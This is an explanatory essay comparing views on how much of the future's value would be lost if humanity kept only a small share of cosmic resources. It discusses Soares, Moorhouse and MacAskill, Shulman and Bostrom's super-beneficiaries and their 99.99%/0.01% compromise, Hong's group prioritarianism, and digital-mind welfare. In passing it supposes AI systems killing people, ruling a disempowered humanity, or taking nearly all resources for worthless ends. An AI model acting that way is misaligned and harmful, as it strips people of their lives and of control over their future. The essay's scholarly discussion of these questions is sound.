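Nate Soares thinks one planet is far too little. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says he hasn't thought much about whether humanity would get a small future or none, because it "doesn't much matter" compared with what happens to the resources reachable in the long run. Twenty billion galaxies as bright as the Milky Way give off about 2 × 10^47 watts, while Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 from the Sun. If the value of the future is proportional to the resources that go to good ends, a perfect Earth is worth less than one part in 10^30 of what was possible, which is almost the same as the zero value of extinction.

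One commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and the people they love will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter added that if someone who cares mainly about galaxies tells the public that everybody will die, without carefully checking that it's true, he may frighten people into supporting a cause they don't share. Soares answered that he does expect people to die. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, an outcome he thinks unlikely. He also doubts that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families. He thinks many people who say they do would decide on reflection that they were mistaken.

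Nobody knows what most people would conclude after long reflection, so Soares's guess is hard to test. The commenter is surely right about what people care about now. Their current concerns matter a lot for what anyone may promise or threaten on their behalf, but don't determine how much the galaxies are worth.

### How much a decent future could miss

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, try to measure how far a good future could fall short of the best one. They define value through gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if you would be indifferent between getting it for certain and tossing a coin between the best feasible future and extinction. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go.

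Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people. They live on Earth or beyond it as they choose, with no war, hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds, and wild nature restored. To most people this would sound about as good as things could get. But if value is proportional to resources well used, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible. Anyone who held this view would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can look fanatical.

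Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are few plausible versions of the view that value levels off, so that a hundred billion happy lives already achieve most of the value possible. If value levels off for the universe as a whole, humanity can probably add only a tiny fraction to the total, because the universe is probably big enough to contain a vast number of other civilizations. Even a flattening curve is almost straight over so small a range, so each extra happy life would add about as much value as the last. If only humanity's own contribution levels off, and good and bad things have separate curves, such as 1 − e^(−x), then ten units of good score 0.99995 and one unit of bad scores 0.63. A future with ten parts good to one part bad would therefore score only 0.37. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve makes a common-sense utopia nearly perfect, but Moorhouse and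 MacAskill consider that view implausible for other reasons.

These are good arguments against particular formulas. But someone may be more confident that a hundred billion flourishing people would be a splendid result than they are about anything to do with alien civilizations or the right way to add up bad things. They could reasonably hold on to that judgment and keep looking for a formula.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think a future of any size could go badly wrong in a single respect, such as its treatment of digital minds or its idea of well-being. Their toy model multiplies several scores between 0 and 1 to get the value of the future. Five random scores average 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03. A future that scored 1 on four counts and 0.05 on the fifth would be worth 0.05. This low value depends on multiplying the scores, since their average is 0.81. *Thoughts on William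 MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the scores can't go below zero, although it is easy to imagine futures worse than nothing.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses these ideas to compare ensuring humanity's survival with improving the future if it survives. He puts the chance that humanity survives this century at over 80%, and the value of the future if it does at under 10% of the best feasible. With figures of 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He is less sure that anyone can do much to improve surviving futures. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he once thought the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential,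 then close to 10%, and now 5 to 10%.

MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive, alongside extinction, because he treats both as futures of roughly zero value. A healthy, wealthy humanity living under AI rule would therefore fall in the same 20% as an extinct one. He concedes that most people care more about near-term risks to themselves and their families, which he gives as one reason so few people work on making good futures better. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the essays' authors warns that expressing futures as fractions of the best one has a "missing mood", because a future with a tiny score sounds barren when it might be our own world with all the pain removed.

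The size of the loss also depends on what the AI systems do with the rest. If they turned the galaxies into something nobody could enjoy, Soares would be right that nearly all the value had been lost. If they filled the galaxies with happy digital minds, most of the value might remain, and it would be less obvious that humans should have kept more.

### Beings who could do more with the same resources

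*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) defines a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from whatever it consumes that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings, and they list nine ways to do it.

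Some of the nine ways depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, a digital mind could enjoy the same thing forever without getting bored. Its pleasures might also be far more intense than ours. An animal can lose its whole future in a few seconds in a fire, but no single meal helps it nearly as much as the fire harms it, so natural selection would favor making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers could make a digital mind's best pleasures as strong as the worst pains. If well-being is getting what you want, they could build a mind whose strongest desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Other ways work on almost any theory of well-being. A digital mind needs no house or hospital, and it could experience thousands of years of life in the time a human experiences one.

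Digital minds' low energy needs alone would make the comparison with humans uncomfortable. With hardware as efficient as the brain, the 9 kilowatts an average American uses could run 450 digital minds at 20 watts each. If each of them had a life as good as the American's, a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, would give them the energy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if super-beneficiaries existed and everyone followed simple utilitarian principles, humans would hand over everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful.

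Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that far more ordinary principles lead to similar trouble. Suppose a government shares 90 terawatts equally among ten billion people, so that each gets 9 kilowatts. If a trillion digital minds then come into existence with an equal claim to the power, everyone gets 89 watts, which is less than a human body burns but more than four times what each digital mind needs. A tenfold larger budget would delay this by only three or four doublings of the digital population. If the government instead divided the power according to how much each recipient would benefit, it might have to choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. Equal votes would give the digital majority control over taxes and property.

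A survey suggests that individual super-beneficiaries won't be important soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040. The experts then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, the average was 23.1%, and the most common was zero. Some doubted that engineers could build such minds so quickly, and others saw no commercial reason to. A few thought it made no sense to say that one being could have 1,000 times another's welfare.

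But even ordinary digital minds would cause the basic-income problem if there were enough of them, and the experts were much less skeptical that there would be. Their median estimate was that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Ten years is also short compared with the centuries or more over which anyone would divide up galaxies.

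One way to avoid this problem is never to create such beings. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people, and on that principle nobody wrongs a digital mind by not creating it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of the principle would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which few people accept. The principle also doesn't help once digital minds exist.

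### Nearly everything for them and a little for us

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: humans get all resources (A), super-beneficiaries get all resources (B), or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01% (C). They propose C as a compromise. The ratings for C in the table below come from their chapter. The utilitarian's rating for A assumes, for illustration, that digital minds get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources.

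| Policy | Rating by a total utilitarian | Rating by an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 0.1% | 100% |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | 90% or more |

Policy C does well because the two sides value resources differently. The utilitarian loses exactly the fraction given away, while humans keep most of what they want because 0.01% of a large enough economy would make them very rich. If the economy ran on the Sun's whole output, 0.01% of it would give each of ten billion people 3.8 terawatts, slightly more than all the electricity the world generates today.

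The 90% figure is roughly right if people value every doubling of their resources equally. If ten billion people shared all the light of 20 billion galaxies, each would have an energy supply about 111 doublings above what an American uses. With 0.01% of that light, each would be about 97 doublings above, so C would be worth 88% as much as A. If they had only the Sun to share, the figures would be 42 and 29 doublings, and C would be worth about 68% as much as A. The compromise therefore becomes more attractive as the economy grows. It is also close to perfect for anyone whose wants are limited.

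Both sides also have reason to prefer C to a fight. A utilitarian should choose C over any attempt at B that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending with nothing. Someone who thinks C is 90% as good as A should choose it over any attempt at A that has more than a 10% chance of ending in B. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone unsure which moral theory is right can treat C as a hedge.

However, it suits fewer people than it seems to. A person who wanted the galaxies for human civilization and valued each one equally would rate C at 0.01%. C is an answer to Soares only if the beings who receive the other 99.99% live good lives. An AI that cared about nothing of value and left humans 0.01% would produce the same split, and Soares would still count nearly everything as lost.

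The 0.01% is also much larger than the share usually proposed in the small-share argument, about 100,000 times the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest three possible minimums for humanity, and say the case for a minimum gets weaker as it gets larger. The first is a fantastically good life for everybody. The second is a quadrillionth of the reachable universe for each person, or about two million stars each. For ten billion people, that would total 0.001%. The third is about 10% of everything for the humans alive at the time.

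The two sides might not want the same resources. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarians don't care when or where good lives occur, so their share could be mostly in distant galaxies and the far future, while humans who want comfort soon could have the resources nearby. Forethought similarly thinks trade or compromise between groups with different values is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future.

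Keeping the agreement would be harder than writing it, since the digital minds would vastly outnumber humans and think much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the deal and build successors who will do the same. They compare this to how societies already support minorities with expensive needs, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

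Building minds that accept less than an equal share seems like cheating, and most people would object to parents who engineered obedient children. Shulman and Bostrom answer that whoever designs a digital mind has to give it some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. They are right that the designer has to choose, but that doesn't make every choice acceptable. A designer who could have built minds that wanted equal treatment, but built contented subordinates instead, would still have to justify that decision.

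### A case against replacement

The philosopher Frank Hong thinks that people who care only about well-being need a better reason to keep humans around. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's well-being. Replacing the human with those minds would raise both total and average well-being. It would also be an improvement on the prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to the worse off, because ten minds at least as happy as the human they replaced still add up to more. By all three measures, repeating the swap until no humans remained would make the world better at each step.

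Hong blocks the argument by applying the prioritarian idea to groups. On his view, the more well-being a group already has in total, the less any addition to it counts. If digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and value rises with the square root of a group's well-being, then the value of the world is

√(1000 × y) + √x

where y and x are the percentages of all resources that go to digital minds and to humans. This is highest when humans get about 0.1%. If digital minds are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get 0.01%, the same figure as in policy C.

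The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Hong notes that replacing the square root with a logarithm makes the best split about half and half. The choice also determines how bad it would be to replace humans entirely. With the square root, a world without humans is only 0.05% worse than the best split, which gives little reason to preserve humanity, while with the logarithm it is infinitely worse. Hong gives no independent reason to choose one curve over the other.

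Hong's view also depends on how individuals are divided into groups. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and digital minds are one group, it gives no protection against replacement. He says that only differences that help explain large gaps in well-being should count, and the difference between humans and super-beneficiaries would certainly qualify. To avoid implying that splitting a population in two could by itself improve the world, he adds that worlds containing different groups can't be ranked against each other. It follows that there is no reason to create super-beneficiaries. It also follows, as he admits, that creating a new group by oppressing people wouldn't make the world worse, which is hard to believe.

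### If the rest goes badly

All these comparisons assume that the digital minds are happy. About a fifth of the experts who answered Caviola and Saad's question about this expected more suffering than happiness among digital minds ten years after the first one is created. Their reasons included painful training, monotonous work, and owners who don't believe their software can feel anything. If one digital mind could enjoy thousands of times as much happiness as a human, another could presumably suffer thousands of times as much.

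A comfortable human share would not prevent this. Shulman and Bostrom think almost everyone could agree to forbid superhumanly bad lives, even at some sacrifice to humans, because people can thrive without them. In their later paper, they add that society would have to be able to inspect any computer powerful enough to hold such a mind, including privately owned ones. People who had kept 0.01% of the resources and no power over the rest would have no way to require such inspections.
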